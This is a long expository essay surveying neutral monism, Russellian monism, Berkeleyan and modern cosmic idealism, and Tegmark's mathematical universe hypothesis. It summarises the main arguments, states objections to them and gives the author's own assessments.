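In *The Case for Mach's Neutral Monism* (2021), Banks argues that Mach's elements can exist when nobody senses them, though Lenin assumed they could not. When people look at a chair, they add its unseen back in thought, and Banks thinks Mach believed that there really are elements there, with effects of their own. Friedrich Adler asked Mach whether some elements belong to an object but to no subject. Mach answered that he assumed similar elements in animals, plants and inorganic bodies, but only provisionally, and that he had not gone further because he feared the "metaphysical abyss". He also predicted in print that hunger would turn out to be not so different from the tendency of sulphuric acid to react with zinc.

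Preston (2021), in *Phenomenalism, or Neutral Monism, in Mach's Analysis of Sensations?*, agrees that Mach was not an idealist and finds enough evidence for this in *The Analysis of Sensations*, the book that Lenin attacked. Mach warned readers there that the elements are sensations only in certain connections and are physical objects in others. In the preface to a later edition, he complained that people had understood some passages in a "one-sided idealistic sense". Preston takes Mach's remark that the world consists only of our sensations as a denial that unknowable things lie behind them.

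Some of Mach's arguments are still awkward for this reading. Preston points out that a white ball only looks yellow to somebody who has taken a drug, so Mach's example works only if the ball is the same thing as its appearances. Preston also doubts that Mach can allow elements that nobody senses, and argues that the theory is no longer neutral if some elements have only physical connections. That seems to depend on the test for neutrality. An unsensed element fails any test that requires both mental and physical connections, but it can still be neither mental nor physical in itself.

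Unsensed elements therefore let Mach avoid idealism, but nobody can say what they are like, only what they do. Lenin's complaint that the word "element" is empty is still partly justified.

### Russell's argument from structure

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that physicists are in the same position with everything they study. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote his claim that "it is only structure that we can validly infer" from perceptions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

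1. People know about events outside their own experience only by inference from their perceptions.
2. They can infer how those events are structured, but not what the events are like in themselves.
3. So physicists know only the structure of the physical world.
4. Perceptions are themselves events in the brain, and people do know what their perceptions are like.
5. So people know what a few physical events are like in themselves, and they have no right to say that the others are very different.

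Sounds illustrate the second step. Someone who hears three notes of different pitch can infer that something outside them varies in the same order, but it could be anything that comes in an order. Physicists can add that it is the frequency of a vibration in the air, but they describe air in terms of molecules, and molecules in terms of particles that attract and repel one another. They never say what any of these things is like apart from its relations to the others. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that if people knew only structure, they would know almost nothing about the world except how many things are in it.

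The fourth step departs from Mach and James. They thought that the red patch someone sees when looking at a tomato is part of the tomato, whereas in 1927 Russell put it in the person's brain. This explains how two people can see the same tomato as different shades without either being mistaken about their own brain. But on this view people don't perceive the tomato directly, so Russell again had to explain how they know it exists.

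Russell argued that brains could contain red patches even though a surgeon who opens a skull finds none, because the surgeon observes the brain event from outside, while the patient has it. On his view, all natural events differ from the way they look to an observer, and a person's own brain is the only case in which both the event and its appearance are available to that person. Banks (2010), in *Neutral monism reconsidered*, defends this answer but admits that it seems inadequate, because it does not explain why a cluster of cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals should look like a colour even from the inside.

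Russell concluded only that people do not know enough about matter to be sure that it is unlike experience. This ignorance is not evidence that matter is like experience, and Russell did not end up close to panpsychism. In 1946 he described himself as "increasingly materialistic" about what exists, and in 1958 he wrote that he would regard all events as physical.

### Russellian monism

Russellian monists base a theory of consciousness on Russell's view that physics describes how matter behaves but not its intrinsic properties. Physicists say that an electron has negative charge, which means that it repels other electrons and attracts protons. Russellian monists think that the electron must have an intrinsic property that makes it behave this way. They also think that consciousness consists of these same intrinsic properties, or of many of them together.

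Russellian monism tries to keep both causal closure and the irreducibility of experience. When someone stubs a toe and cries out, a physiologist can in principle trace the cry to events in the nerves, without invoking a soul or leaving any energy unaccounted for. But the physiologist describes those events only from outside. On this view, the pain, or what makes it up, is the inner nature of some of those events, so it is not a second cause competing with them. Nobody could deduce the pain from the physiologist's description, which leaves out inner natures. What Mary discovers when she sees red is part of the inner nature of colour vision. Zombies are possible if they only have to share our structure, since that structure could have other inner natures, or perhaps none.

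If something painless could fill the same role in a zombie's brain, the feeling of pain may seem to make no difference to the cry, which is part of the problem with epiphenomenalism. A Russellian monist can answer that pain still causes the cry even if something else could have done so, just as the actor on stage tonight is the one speaking even if another could have played Hamlet. This seems right, and it gives a better reason to count pain as a cause than Chalmers's original dualism did, but it does not answer James's question of why burns hurt.

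Russellian monists disagree about what the intrinsic properties are. Panpsychists such as Galen Strawson and Philip Goff think they are experiences, presumably very simple ones for an electron. That makes it less mysterious that there is experience in brains, but panpsychists have to explain how these simple experiences combine into a person's experience.

In the neutral version, the intrinsic properties are neither physical nor experiential, though they make up experiences when suitably arranged. Chalmers calls this panprotopsychism and has explored it for many years without settling on it. Strawson objects that nothing wholly without experience could add up to experience. Another difficulty is that this version describes the intrinsic properties only by what they are not. Sam Coleman avoids this difficulty by proposing that they are qualities such as redness and sweetness, which exist whether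 or not anyone is aware of them. His proposal is close to what Mach and James believed, and Chalmers's objection about awareness applies to it too. It is also hard to see how being red could make an electron repel other electrons.

Physicalist versions, such as those of Daniel Stoljar, Derk Pereboom and Barbara Montero, treat the intrinsic properties as physical even though physicists do not describe them. The difference from the neutral version may be mostly verbal, since both sides believe that consciousness is produced by properties that are not experiences and that physics leaves out, and they disagree about whether to call those properties "physical". Both are further from ordinary materialism than the name "physicalist" suggests, because Place, Smart and Putnam did not think that explaining pain would require anything that physics leaves out.

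### The prospects for a revival

In 2010 Banks judged the chances of a revival of neutral monism "probably slight". He thought its ideas about causes and qualities were too far from those philosophers of mind were using, and that the new theories inspired by Russell were moving towards panpsychism, which he considered less interesting and probably false. He suggested that neutral monists would do better to work on causation, in the philosophy of science.

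His own proposal shows why. Banks saw no need to put ingredients of experience into electrons. A sensation of green could instead be the inner nature of a large pattern of neurons, and have the effects that the pattern has as a whole. Chalmers had already objected that such a sensation would have no effects if the smallest parts of the brain settle what happens. Banks answered that patterns can obey laws of their own. For example, one exact arrangement of neurons might have a 50% chance of turning into another, while arrangements of the same general type as the first have a 90% chance of turning into some arrangement of the same type as the second.

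The numbers are consistent, but they are not enough to prove Banks's point. Anyone who knew the chances for every exact arrangement, and how often each arrangement occurs, could calculate the 90%, so the law about types may be only a summary of what the parts do. Non-reductive physicalists have the same difficulty with Kim's exclusion argument. Banks would find it harder to use their reply, because he would have to show that the neurons could not have been the same without the sensation.

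Neutral monism has done better since 2010 than Banks expected. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Thomas Nagel wrote that the evidence favours some form of it over materialism, idealism and dualism, though he also described his view as a form of panpsychism. Banks published a book-length defence in 2014, and Coleman has developed his theory in papers since that year. By the time he wrote his chapter on Mach, Banks could imagine a revival of Mach's work alongside Russell's. In a 2023 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says neutral monism is becoming "a live option" again.

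Much of this work is only loosely neutral. Banks called his own theory "a kind of physicalism" and expected that wires carrying exactly the same pattern of energy as a brain seeing blue would also see blue. Nagel's basic elements have mental or nearly mental properties. Russell's argument about structure has attracted many more philosophers than the claim that the world is neither mental nor physical, and it is just as useful to someone who thinks the inner nature of everything is mental.

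## Idealism: from Berkeley to a conscious cosmos

Many present-day idealists begin, as Russellian monists do, with the idea that physicists describe only the structure of matter, and they suggest that experience is what has this structure. George Berkeley, an Irish bishop and still the best-known idealist, began with ordinary perception. He asked what people mean when they say that a table exists, and concluded that matter, understood as something that exists without any mind perceiving it, is impossible.

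### Berkeley's argument

In *A Treatise concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley divides everything that exists into minds, which perceive and will, and ideas, which minds perceive. His "ideas" include sensations such as colours and smells as well as thoughts and memories. An apple is a certain colour, taste, smell, shape and firmness that people have found together and given a single name. For an idea, to be is to be perceived, and for a mind, to be is to perceive. His main argument is short:

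1. People perceive apples, tables and trees by their senses.
2. Ideas are all that anyone perceives by the senses.
3. An idea cannot exist unless some mind perceives it.
4. So apples, tables and trees cannot exist unless some mind perceives them.

Berkeley denies that ideas are copies of material things outside the mind. He argues that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea", since it makes no sense to say that a colour resembles something invisible. Many philosophers of his time accepted this for colours and smells but thought that matter really had shape and motion. Berkeley replies that people know shape and motion by sight and touch too, so these are also ideas. His reply is effective against anyone who thinks that perceptions resemble matter, but less so against Russell, who claimed only that events outside the mind share the structure of perceptions.

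Berkeley also challenges readers to imagine trees in a park with nobody there to perceive them. He says that anyone who tries is thinking of the trees, so the trees are in a mind. But a person can imagine a scene without being part of it, just as a novelist can describe an empty house.

The main argument depends on step 2. "Idea" can mean either the act of perceiving something or the thing perceived. Seeing blue requires a mind, but it doesn't follow that the blue does, as G. E. Moore objected in 1903. The neutral monists did not believe in a separate act of seeing, but they still thought the blue could exist outside any mind. Berkeley's case is strongest for pain, and he relied on this when he argued that intense heat is a pain and so cannot be in the fire.

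### Oars, dreams and unseen trees

If a thing is just what people perceive, it is hard to see how anyone could perceive it wrongly. For example, an oar with one end in the water looks crooked. Berkeley, in *Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), answers that a person looking at it really does see something crooked. The mistake is to infer that the oar will feel crooked, or will still look crooked out of the water. Dreams are usually fainter and more confused than waking life, and even a vivid dream does not fit with what happens before and after it. Berkeley points out that believers in matter must also tell dreams from reality by some difference they can perceive, and he can use the same difference.

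Berkeley thought that a tree continues to exist when no human or animal perceives it, because God still does. He noticed that when he opened his eyes in daylight, he could not choose what to see, so his own will did not cause his sensations. He thought that ideas could not cause them either, because ideas are passive and only minds act. He concluded that another mind produces people's sensations, and that the order and regularity of those sensations show it to be the mind of God.

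In Berkeley's system, what people call the laws of nature are the rules by which God produces sensations. If someone stubs a toe, the sight of the toe hitting the table leg and the pain that follows are two ideas connected by God's rules. When one person waves to another, the first person's will moves the arm, but God makes the second person see it. Unlike Malebranche, Berkeley gave people a limited power to move their own limbs, so a murderer is still responsible for the blow.

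Even if only minds can be causes, Berkeley's argument for God shows only that some mind causes people to see the tree, not that this mind perceives the tree at night. Berkeley also held that God perceives nothing by sense and feels no pain, so what God has in mind when nobody is in the park can hardly be the greenness and roughness that made up the tree during the day. Berkeley sometimes wrote that things "or their archetypes" exist in God's mind, but then the tree that lasts through the night may not be the tree that people see.

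### Mill's possibilities

John Stuart Mill wanted to keep Berkeley's account of matter without relying on God. In *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, an 1865 book chapter, he considers a piece of white paper on a table. When he goes into another room, he can't see the paper but believes it is still there. Mill thinks this amounts to believing that he would see it if he went back, and that he would have seen it at any moment in between. He concludes that matter is "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation". On this view, Calcutta would still exist if everyone in it suddenly died, because anyone who went there would have the sensations of being in Calcutta.

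Mill also explains why people think that matter is something more than possible sensations. Possible sensations come in groups, so someone who sees the paper can expect to be able to touch it as well. The possibilities also change when nobody is having the sensations, as when a fire goes out while everyone is asleep. And two people in a room can share the possibility of seeing the paper, though neither has the other's sensations. So the possibilities come to seem more real than the sensations, and people start to think of them as a separate thing that causes the sensations. This is a plausible account of how the belief in matter arises, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

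Mill's view is a form of phenomenalism, the theory that facts about physical things are facts about actual and possible experiences. Chalmers thinks the most important objection is that it leaves the order among these experiences unexplained. A table looks one way from the door, a slightly different way from the window, and much the same tomorrow. Most people explain this by saying that one table causes all these experiences. A phenomenalist who thinks that nothing lies behind the possible experiences cannot give this explanation, because on that view the table consists of those experiences. Every fact about what someone would see from some place is then basic, and it is an enormous coincidence that these facts fit together.

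Michael Pelczar, a present-day phenomenalist, tries to reduce the coincidence. He argues that a smaller set of facts about possible experiences can explain most of the others, and that this set amounts to the laws of nature and the conditions on which they operate. Chalmers replies that the smaller set is still vast, because it has to ensure that the laws of physics seem to hold wherever anyone might look. Pelczar admits this complexity is a disadvantage but thinks belief in a separate physical world has worse problems. Chalmers's objection seems decisive unless those problems are very serious.

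A phenomenalist can also accept that something accounts for the possible experiences, such as Berkeley's God, and deny only that it is physical. But if something has the structure of a table and causes everyone's experiences of the table, it is natural to identify that thing with the table.

### A mental world that exists unobserved

Chalmers distinguishes between anti-realist and realist idealism. Anti-realist idealists think that a table's existence consists in its appearing to exist, or in the fact that it would appear to exist under the right conditions. Realist idealists think that the table is there whether or not it appears to anyone, and that it has the structure physicists describe. Unlike materialists, they think that experiences have this structure. These need not be experiences of a table, and they can occur when no one is observing the table, just as one person's headache does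 not depend on anyone else noticing it.

Anti-realists usually come to idealism through worries about how anyone could know about a world beyond appearances, while realists usually come to it looking for a place for consciousness in nature, and are willing to go well beyond appearances to find one. Chalmers recalls hearing somewhere that philosophers start as materialists, become dualists, then panpsychists, and end up as idealists. He has taken the first two steps and "flirted heavily" with the third. He thinks that the familiar objections to idealism mostly apply to the anti-realist kind, and that philosophers have examined the realist kind much less thoroughly.

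A realist idealist has to say whose experiences make up the world. Chalmers considers three answers: people and animals (macro-idealism), particles (micro-idealism), and the universe or a god (cosmic idealism).

Macro-idealism is the least promising form, because the experiences of people and animals seem too few to settle every physical fact, such as where a particle is in a galaxy without life. Some people look to quantum mechanics for support, since physicists sometimes say that observation creates reality. But the best-known theory of this kind, in which consciousness makes a quantum system take on a definite state, is usually a form of dualism, because the quantum system is not itself mental.

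The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman holds that the objects people perceive are like icons on a computer screen, which are useful but don't resemble what is behind them. He thinks a network of "conscious agents" is behind them, and calls this view conscious realism. Chalmers finds it unclear whether all the agents are about the size of people and animals. If they are, they cannot explain the order in the rest of nature. If some are as small as particles or as large as the universe, Hoffman needs one of the other two kinds of idealism.

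### Minds the size of particles

Micro-idealism is the view that everything concrete is grounded in the experiences of quarks, photons and other fundamental particles. Panpsychists who are Russellian monists say that simple experiences are the inner nature of mass and charge, and micro-idealists add that particles have no other basic properties. This view is simpler than one that combines mental and non-mental properties, and it requires minds to interact only with other minds. Even so, Chalmers knows of no philosopher who is committed to it.

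Distance is a problem for micro-idealism. A particle's mass comes in amounts, so it could perhaps be an experience that comes in degrees. But distance is a relation between two particles, so a micro-idealist needs a relation between two minds to play the same role. The most familiar relation between experiences holds within one mind, as when someone sees a flash and hears a bang together. Two people can feel empathy or attend to the same thing, but this seems to depend only on what happens in each of them separately.

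The micro-idealist could treat space as a single mental thing in which all the particles are located, but that brings in a cosmic mind. The micro-idealist could instead say that space is not fundamental, as some quantum gravity physicists believe. But most of their theories derive space from something else with a geometry, which would also need a mental explanation. A third option is to accept space and time as non-mental and settle for a view that is nearly idealist.

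A particle's experiences also have to explain what it tends to do, which raises a similar difficulty. Hedda Hassel Mørch suggests that some experiences have effects by their nature. On her view, pain could not exist without inclining whoever feels it to avoid something. This would answer William James's question of why burns hurt. Under Chalmers's psychophysical laws, it is a matter of luck that they do. It is much harder to think of a feeling that would make an electron repel other electrons and do nothing else.

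The most serious difficulty for micro-idealists is the combination problem, which panpsychists also face. Both must explain how the experiences of many small subjects make up the experience of one large one. In James's classic example from *The Principles of Psychology*, twelve men are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, and however hard they think, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. It is also unclear how a few basic feelings in particles could yield both the taste of coffee and the look of purple. And a brain has billions of cells in a complicated arrangement, but a headache does not seem to have anything like that structure.

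Some panpsychists say that particles' minds produce human minds as something extra, according to a law of nature. These panpsychists have the same difficulty with causal closure as dualists.

Ramm argues in *Panpsychism and the First-Person Perspective* that the combination problem seems so hard because people picture minds as ghosts trapped inside things. He builds on the ideas of Douglas Harding, a twentieth-century mystic who noticed that he could not see his own head, only an opening filled with the world. On this view, everything is one or more perceivers, and exists by appearing to others. The same person appears as a human being from a few metres away, as cells from much closer, and as part of a planet from the moon. Since everything has observers, the world does not need God to perceive it. Ramm suggests that minds without walls could overlap. But James's twelve men are a problem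 even if their minds are not inside their heads, because each man is aware of only one word of the sentence. Ramm also leaves a full account of space for later, though the theory depends on observers being at different distances.

The main reason for attributing minds to particles may be weaker than it looks. Meixner (2016), in *Idealism and panpsychism*, points out that iron rusts even though no single iron atom does. Likewise, living tissue might be conscious even if its atoms are not. James joked that calling the first consciousness very small was no better an excuse than that of a girl in a novel who said her illegitimate baby was only a small one.

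### One mind that contains many

Cosmic idealists start with one large mind, so they do not have to explain how small minds combine. They hold that the universe as a whole has experiences with the structure physicists describe, and that a table leg is a feature of those experiences. These experiences might be like seeing, thinking or imagining, but Chalmers thinks they are probably unlike anything a human has felt.

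Cosmic idealism makes space less of a problem, because experiences in a single mind can have something like spatial relations. Two patches of colour in one person's field of vision, for example, are side by side. It is still unclear how an experience could have the structure of relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. The view also suits quantum mechanics, because a quantum state often belongs to a whole system and not to its separate particles.

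Cosmic idealists must explain how one mind could contain many others, which Chalmers calls the constitution problem. We can seemingly conceive of a cosmic mind with all its experiences but no human minds. If whatever is conceivable is possible, the cosmic mind is not enough for human minds to exist. This argument has the same form as the zombie argument against materialism, so it is especially awkward for idealists who rejected materialism because of that argument.

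Philip Goff suggests that human minds are parts of the cosmic mind. But a person's visual experiences are part of that person's mind, and they do not seem to belong to a second person who can only see. Goff answers that the cosmic mind has unknown non-mental properties that allow it to contain human minds, which means giving up idealism. Some Buddhist philosophers hold that there are experiences but no subjects. That removes the question of how one subject contains another, but experiences still come in separate bundles. Someone who stubs a toe experiences the pain together with the sight of the table but not with a neighbour's daydream, and a single cosmic bundle would have to include these divisions.

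Chalmers finds it more promising to say that every person is identical to the cosmic subject. Any two people would then be the same subject, and each would have all the experiences in the universe. Both claims seem obviously false, so anyone who accepts them has to explain why people are so badly mistaken.

### Kastrup's dissociated universe

Bernardo Kastrup bases his explanation on dissociative identity disorder (formerly multiple personality disorder), in which a patient seems to have several personalities, or "alters". In *The Universe in Consciousness*, Kastrup (2018) holds that there is only one consciousness and that living things are its alters. The inanimate world, in his view, is how its other thoughts look to them. When someone stubs a toe on a table leg, the leg is the outward appearance of something in the cosmic mind, and the toe is part of the outward appearance of an alter.

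The evidence that dissociation can happen comes from patients. Scientific American's *Could Multiple Personality Disorder Explain Life, the Universe and Everything?* (2018), which Kastrup wrote with Adam Crabtree and Edward Kelly, describes a woman in Germany some of whose alters claimed to be blind. When a blind alter was in control, scalp recordings did not show the usual brain activity for sight, although her eyes were open. The activity returned when a sighted alter took over. A sceptical reply with the same title, on Pocketmags, questions whether this case and a study of blood flow in patients' brains prove that the disorder is real.

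Even if the disorder is exactly as Kastrup believes, it is a weak model for the universe. In *Alters of the Cosmos* (2018), on the blog Conscious Entities, Peter Hankins asks why a patient's alters do not each get a new body if dissociation in the cosmic mind produces bodies. Kastrup answers in *Response to Peter Hankins* (2018) that one should look for an equivalent of the different bodies. He can point to the different patterns of brain activity that the woman's alters seem to have had, and say that this is how dissociation within a person looks from outside. That is a fair answer, but the woman's alters took turns controlling one body, whereas billions of people are awake at the same time. Kastrup thinks that a patient's alters can also be conscious simultaneously, but this is difficult to establish because only one of them can speak at a time.

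Chalmers is more concerned about what could divide the universe. In a patient, something presumably blocks one alter's access to another's memories, and psychologists can look for it. Nobody has identified anything similar in the universe. On Chalmers's reading, Kastrup's theory also implies that people are unaware of almost all their experiences. Something like this may happen on a small scale, since the philosopher Ned Block has argued that people see more than they can report. Chalmers thinks the view is coherent and worth taking seriously. But at best the analogy shows that one mind can lose track of some of its experiences, and Kastrup needs it to show that this is enough to make a new person.

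In a recent defence of cosmic idealism, *The Many Within the One*, Belli and Lacin (2026) combine Kastrup's idealism with quantum theory and panprotopsychism. They say that the universal consciousness becomes many by "self-differentiation", but this term only names what cosmic idealists have to explain. The combination is also odd, because panprotopsychists think that the world's basic properties are not experiences, and Kastrup thinks that they are.

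Meixner tries to keep people distinct from one another. Drawing on the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, he begins by noting that people tell appearance from reality by comparing an experience with further experiences. He therefore suggests that what an object really is depends on how it figures in all experiences together. But experiences scattered among different people cannot be compared unless they all belong to one subject. Meixner therefore proposes that every experience a person has belongs both to that person and to a single "transcendental subject", of which the person is a local projection. He thinks people approach its point of view whenever they stand back from their own experiences and correct them. This describes objectivity well, but someone can try to be impartial without there being an impartial mind to approach. "Projection" also needs as much explanation as dissociation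 does.

### What the cosmic mind would be like

Chalmers raises two further difficulties. One comes from Moore's distinction between an experience and its object. When someone sees blue, they seem to be aware of something other than their own experience. If the cosmic mind likewise seems to see a world outside itself, it must be hallucinating, because nothing exists outside it. A cosmic idealist can say that the mind is only imagining this world. Philosophers of the Advaita Vedanta and Yogacara schools in India gave a bolder answer, that experience at the deepest level is not divided into a subject and an object, though it is hard to know what such an experience would be like.

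The other difficulty is that the cosmic mind looks very little like a mind. If its experiences have exactly the structure of physics, it follows the equations of physics and does little or no reasoning or valuing. Idealists could attribute extra thoughts to it, but there is no evidence for them unless they affect what physicists observe. Chalmers suggests that such thoughts could matter if a vast intelligence imagines universes to find out what would happen in them, and ours might be one of these. Its reasons for imagining our universe would then explain why the universe exists, though everything people know about would be a minor part of its thinking.

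Chalmers concludes that cosmic idealism is the best kind of idealism and about as promising as any kind of panpsychism. This is a weak endorsement, since he considers every position on the mind-body problem implausible, including "none of the above". His ranking seems right on space and physics, but it is less clear that explaining how one mind divides into many is easier than explaining how many combine into one.

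### Brains

Idealists accept that a blow to the head can knock someone out and that an anaesthetic can stop the pain of a stubbed toe, but they disagree with the many people who think such facts refute idealism.

Berkeley argued that a brain is something people can see and touch, so it is a collection of ideas, and it would be absurd for one idea in the mind to produce all the others. In his view, God follows a rule by which certain changes in the brain accompany certain sensations, but the brain itself has no causal power. This left Berkeley, like Malebranche, to explain why people have such elaborate brains. He answered that God works by general rules so that people can learn what to expect, and that the mechanism of the body is part of this regular order.

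Meixner accepts that brains affect consciousness, but thinks experiences explain physical things at the most fundamental level. For example, a certain body is mine because of how I experience it: I feel that I am inside it, I can move it at once, and when I touch it I also feel the touch. People do not normally experience their brains this way, and have to discover that they depend on a brain, as they discover that they depend on air. Meixner regards this dependence as a brute fact, and argues that idealists are no more obliged to explain it than anyone else. But materialists do explain it, because they think experiences are brain processes or depend entirely on them.

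Realist idealists can answer better by saying that a brain is how certain experiences appear from outside, so anything that changes the brain changes the experiences. On their view, an anaesthetic is also mental in its inner nature, and it is not surprising that one mental process affects another. This account is consistent with everything neuroscientists have found, but their findings do not favour it over materialism or any other view on which brains and experiences change together.

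### An older kind of idealism

In *Two comments on Chalmers classification of idealism*, Korth argues that sorting idealists by the size of the minds they consider fundamental misses what most of them cared about. Chalmers was looking for a place for consciousness in the physical world, whereas Korth says idealists traditionally wanted to account for things that are not in space, such as goodness and numbers. They thought that space derives from a reality that is not fundamentally spatial, so it makes little sense to ask whether the basic elements of that reality are as small as quarks or as large as the cosmos. Chalmers himself finds it hard to place either Leibniz or Berkeley in a single category, which supports Korth's objection.

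Korth also says traditional idealists treated subjects as basic elements that act on other elements, and did not try to build them from anything smaller. A very simple subject might be able to choose only whether to do something slightly earlier or later, which physicists would see as random noise, while a more complicated one could write poems. Each is a unified subject from the start, so the combination problem does not arise.

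This avoids the problem by assuming the existence of subjects like us, which micro-idealists and cosmic idealists try to explain. It also brings back the difficulty with causal closure, because a poet's choices have to move a pen. Korth accepts that traditional idealists still need to show how a reality outside space could produce the world that physicists describe, and thinks this would require a mathematically consistent reinterpretation of physics. He does not know whether this is possible.

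Korth is right about the history, and the point about numbers matters beyond it. Chalmers's definition of idealism leaves out numbers, but for an idealist in the tradition of Plato, they are among the things the theory most needs to include, and they may be more basic than anything in space.

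## Tegmark's mathematical universe

Max Tegmark believes, as Plato did, that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. Unlike Plato, he holds that the physical world is itself one of these objects, not separate from them. Philosophers call this view Pythagoreanism because, according to an old and probably false story, Pythagoras taught that the world consists of numbers.

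### From an independent world to a mathematical one

Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, starts from an assumption that many physicists share. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is a physical reality completely independent of human beings.
2. A complete description of it must make sense to any intelligent being, even one with no human concepts.
3. A description without human concepts can only specify abstract elements and the relations between them, and that is what a mathematical structure is.
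4. So some mathematical structure matches physical reality exactly.
5. Two structures that match exactly are the same structure.
6. So physical reality is a mathematical structure.

Tegmark calls the conclusion the mathematical universe hypothesis. Some interpreters of quantum mechanics reject the first premise because they think there is no reality without observation. A phenomenalist such as Mill would also reject it. Most materialists and dualists accept it.

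Tegmark calls human concepts "baggage". A physics textbook contains equations, but also words such as "particle" that connect the equations to what people see. The Norse myth of a giant tree that supports the earth is all baggage, since it defines neither "tree" nor "earth". A physicist could reduce the baggage by describing a tree as an arrangement of atoms, and the atoms as a state of quantum fields. Tegmark thinks a final theory would have no baggage.

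The smallest interesting example of a description without baggage is the group with two elements. Here it is in three notations:

| With numbers | With letters | With words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | e × e = e | Even and even make even |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | e × a = a | Even and odd make odd |
| 1 + 0 = 1 | a × e = a | Odd and even make odd |
| 1 + 1 = 0 | a × a = e | Odd and odd make even |

The first column is arithmetic on a clock with two hours, where adding 1 twice leads back to 0. Replacing 0 with e, 1 with a, and the plus sign with a multiplication sign turns the first column into the second, and a similar translation gives the third. Mathematicians call descriptions that match in this way isomorphic. All three columns describe one structure, whose two elements have no properties except how they combine.

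Tegmark rejects the objection that the world could match a mathematical structure exactly and still also consist of some kind of stuff. He replies that this stuff would have no observable effects, and that believing in it would go against Karl Popper's view that scientific claims must be testable.

Tegmark also argues from the physicist Eugene Wigner's remark that the usefulness of mathematics in science borders on the mysterious. If the world is a mathematical structure, it is no surprise that simpler structures approximate parts of it. Tegmark also predicts that physicists will keep finding new mathematical regularities. Such discoveries would be weak evidence for his view, because anyone who thinks the world has regular laws would predict the same.

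### The bird, the frog and the stubbed toe

A mathematical structure never changes, but people seem to live in a changing world. To explain this, Tegmark distinguishes between the bird's view, that of a mathematician studying the structure from outside, and the frog's view, that of an observer living in it. The structure corresponds to all of history rather than to a single moment.

Tegmark illustrates this with a simple world of particles that obey Newton's laws. The frog sees a particle moving at a constant speed, and the bird sees a straight strand of uncooked spaghetti stretching through space and time. Where the frog sees two particles orbiting each other, the bird sees two strands wound into a double helix. The frog itself is a thick bundle of strands whose winding corresponds to particles storing and processing information. Tegmark calls such an observer a self-aware substructure.

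To compare a structure with what people observe, a physicist has to derive the frog's view from the bird's. Tegmark suggests starting with symmetries, the ways of rearranging a structure's elements that leave all their relations unchanged. Observers inside the structure could not detect such a rearrangement. For example, a three-dimensional vector space has a special point, the origin. Physical space seems to have none, so the vector space has too much structure to be the space people live in.

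When a person stubs a toe on a table leg, the toe hits the leg and then hurts, as seen from the frog's view. From the bird's view, the bundle that is the person meets the bundle that is the table leg, and further along the person's bundle, the strands wind in the pattern of an injured nervous system.

Tegmark says little about why pain hurts. In *On Math, Matter and Mind* (Hut, Alford and Tegmark, 2005), a debate among three physicists, he suggests that consciousness is the way information feels when it is processed, but admits that this is unproved. In 2007 he set the question aside, arguing that physicists only have to derive the facts on which all observers can agree, such as whether a door is open, and that a person, a bee and a robot vacuum cleaner can agree on that without having similar experiences. This is reasonable for testing equations, but his hypothesis covers the whole physical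 world, which seems to include pain.

If Chalmers is right that facts about structure entail only more facts about structure, then someone could know the whole mathematical structure of the universe and, like Mary, still not know what it is like to see red. Materialists face the same problem, but Tegmark has fewer possible replies. He cannot say, as a Russellian monist can, that experience is the inner nature of what physicists describe. He rejects inner natures because they would have no observable effects. That seems a fair reason to reject a hidden nature of electrons, but people's belief that they are in pain does not depend on the pain explaining some observation. Tegmark therefore needs functionalism or illusionism to be true, and his argument from an independent reality supports neither.

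### Whether every structure exists

If being a mathematical structure is enough for being a physical world, there seems to be no reason why only one structure should be a world. Tegmark concludes that every mathematical structure is one, and he calls the whole collection the Level IV multiverse. Stephen Hawking asked what "breathes fire into the equations" and makes a universe for them to describe. Tegmark answers that nothing has to, because any structure that contains observers will seem physically real to them.

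Critics often object that, on this view, anything imaginable exists somewhere, including gods and miracles. Tegmark replies that most of what people imagine is too vague to be a structure. Without its baggage, the sentence "God created Adam and Eve" describes only three elements and a relation from the first to each of the others, with no omnipotence involved. The physicist Don Page objected that contradictory structures cannot coexist, since one might contain spacetime while another does not. Tegmark answers that structures do not make claims, so two of them can differ without contradicting each other.

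It is hard to see how anyone could predict anything in Tegmark's multiverse. There might be structures in which observers have had exactly our history until now, but the laws of physics fail tomorrow. To say that this probably won't happen to us, we need a way to assign probabilities to structures, and counting them does not help if there are infinitely many of each kind.

Partly for this reason, Tegmark proposes that only computable structures exist. These are structures whose relations a computer program could work out in a finite number of steps. A finite string of bits, or zeros and ones, is enough to specify each of them, and a string of *n* bits could receive the weight

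$$2^{-n}$$

A 10-bit structure would then have a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit structure about one in a million. Laws that fail tomorrow generally take longer to specify than laws without exceptions, so they would get less weight. This might also explain why the laws of physics are fairly simple.

However, the length of the string depends on the code, and Tegmark admits that no code is the obvious choice. A programming language he later designed illustrates the problem, although he does not use it to assign probabilities. In *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, Tegmark (2026) specifies structures with programs built from nine commands. Programs tend to be slightly longer in a version with only seven commands, and nothing in nature seems to favour one version over the other.

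Tegmark also meant the restriction to computable structures to address Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic, and a program could list the axioms, then some statements about numbers are impossible to prove or refute from them. It is also impossible to use the axioms to prove that they are consistent. Tegmark worried that a universe made of such mathematics might be inconsistent or not fully defined.

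*The Level I Multiverse is not the same as the Level III* (2017) questions whether Gödel's result gives any reason to doubt that the structure of the multiverse is consistent. The paper seems right to question this, since failing to prove that something is consistent is not evidence that it is inconsistent. Tegmark's answer to Page also applies here. If structures make no claims, only theories about them can be inconsistent.

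The worry that a structure might not be fully defined is not much stronger. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. But as Tegmark says, any given program either stops or does not, so there is a definite answer even if nobody can find it. The restriction to computable structures may not avoid Gödel's theorems anyway. Those theorems are about arithmetic, and ordinary arithmetic appears to be computable, since programs can add and multiply whole numbers. To exclude arithmetic, Tegmark has to count questions about all the numbers at once among the structure's relations.

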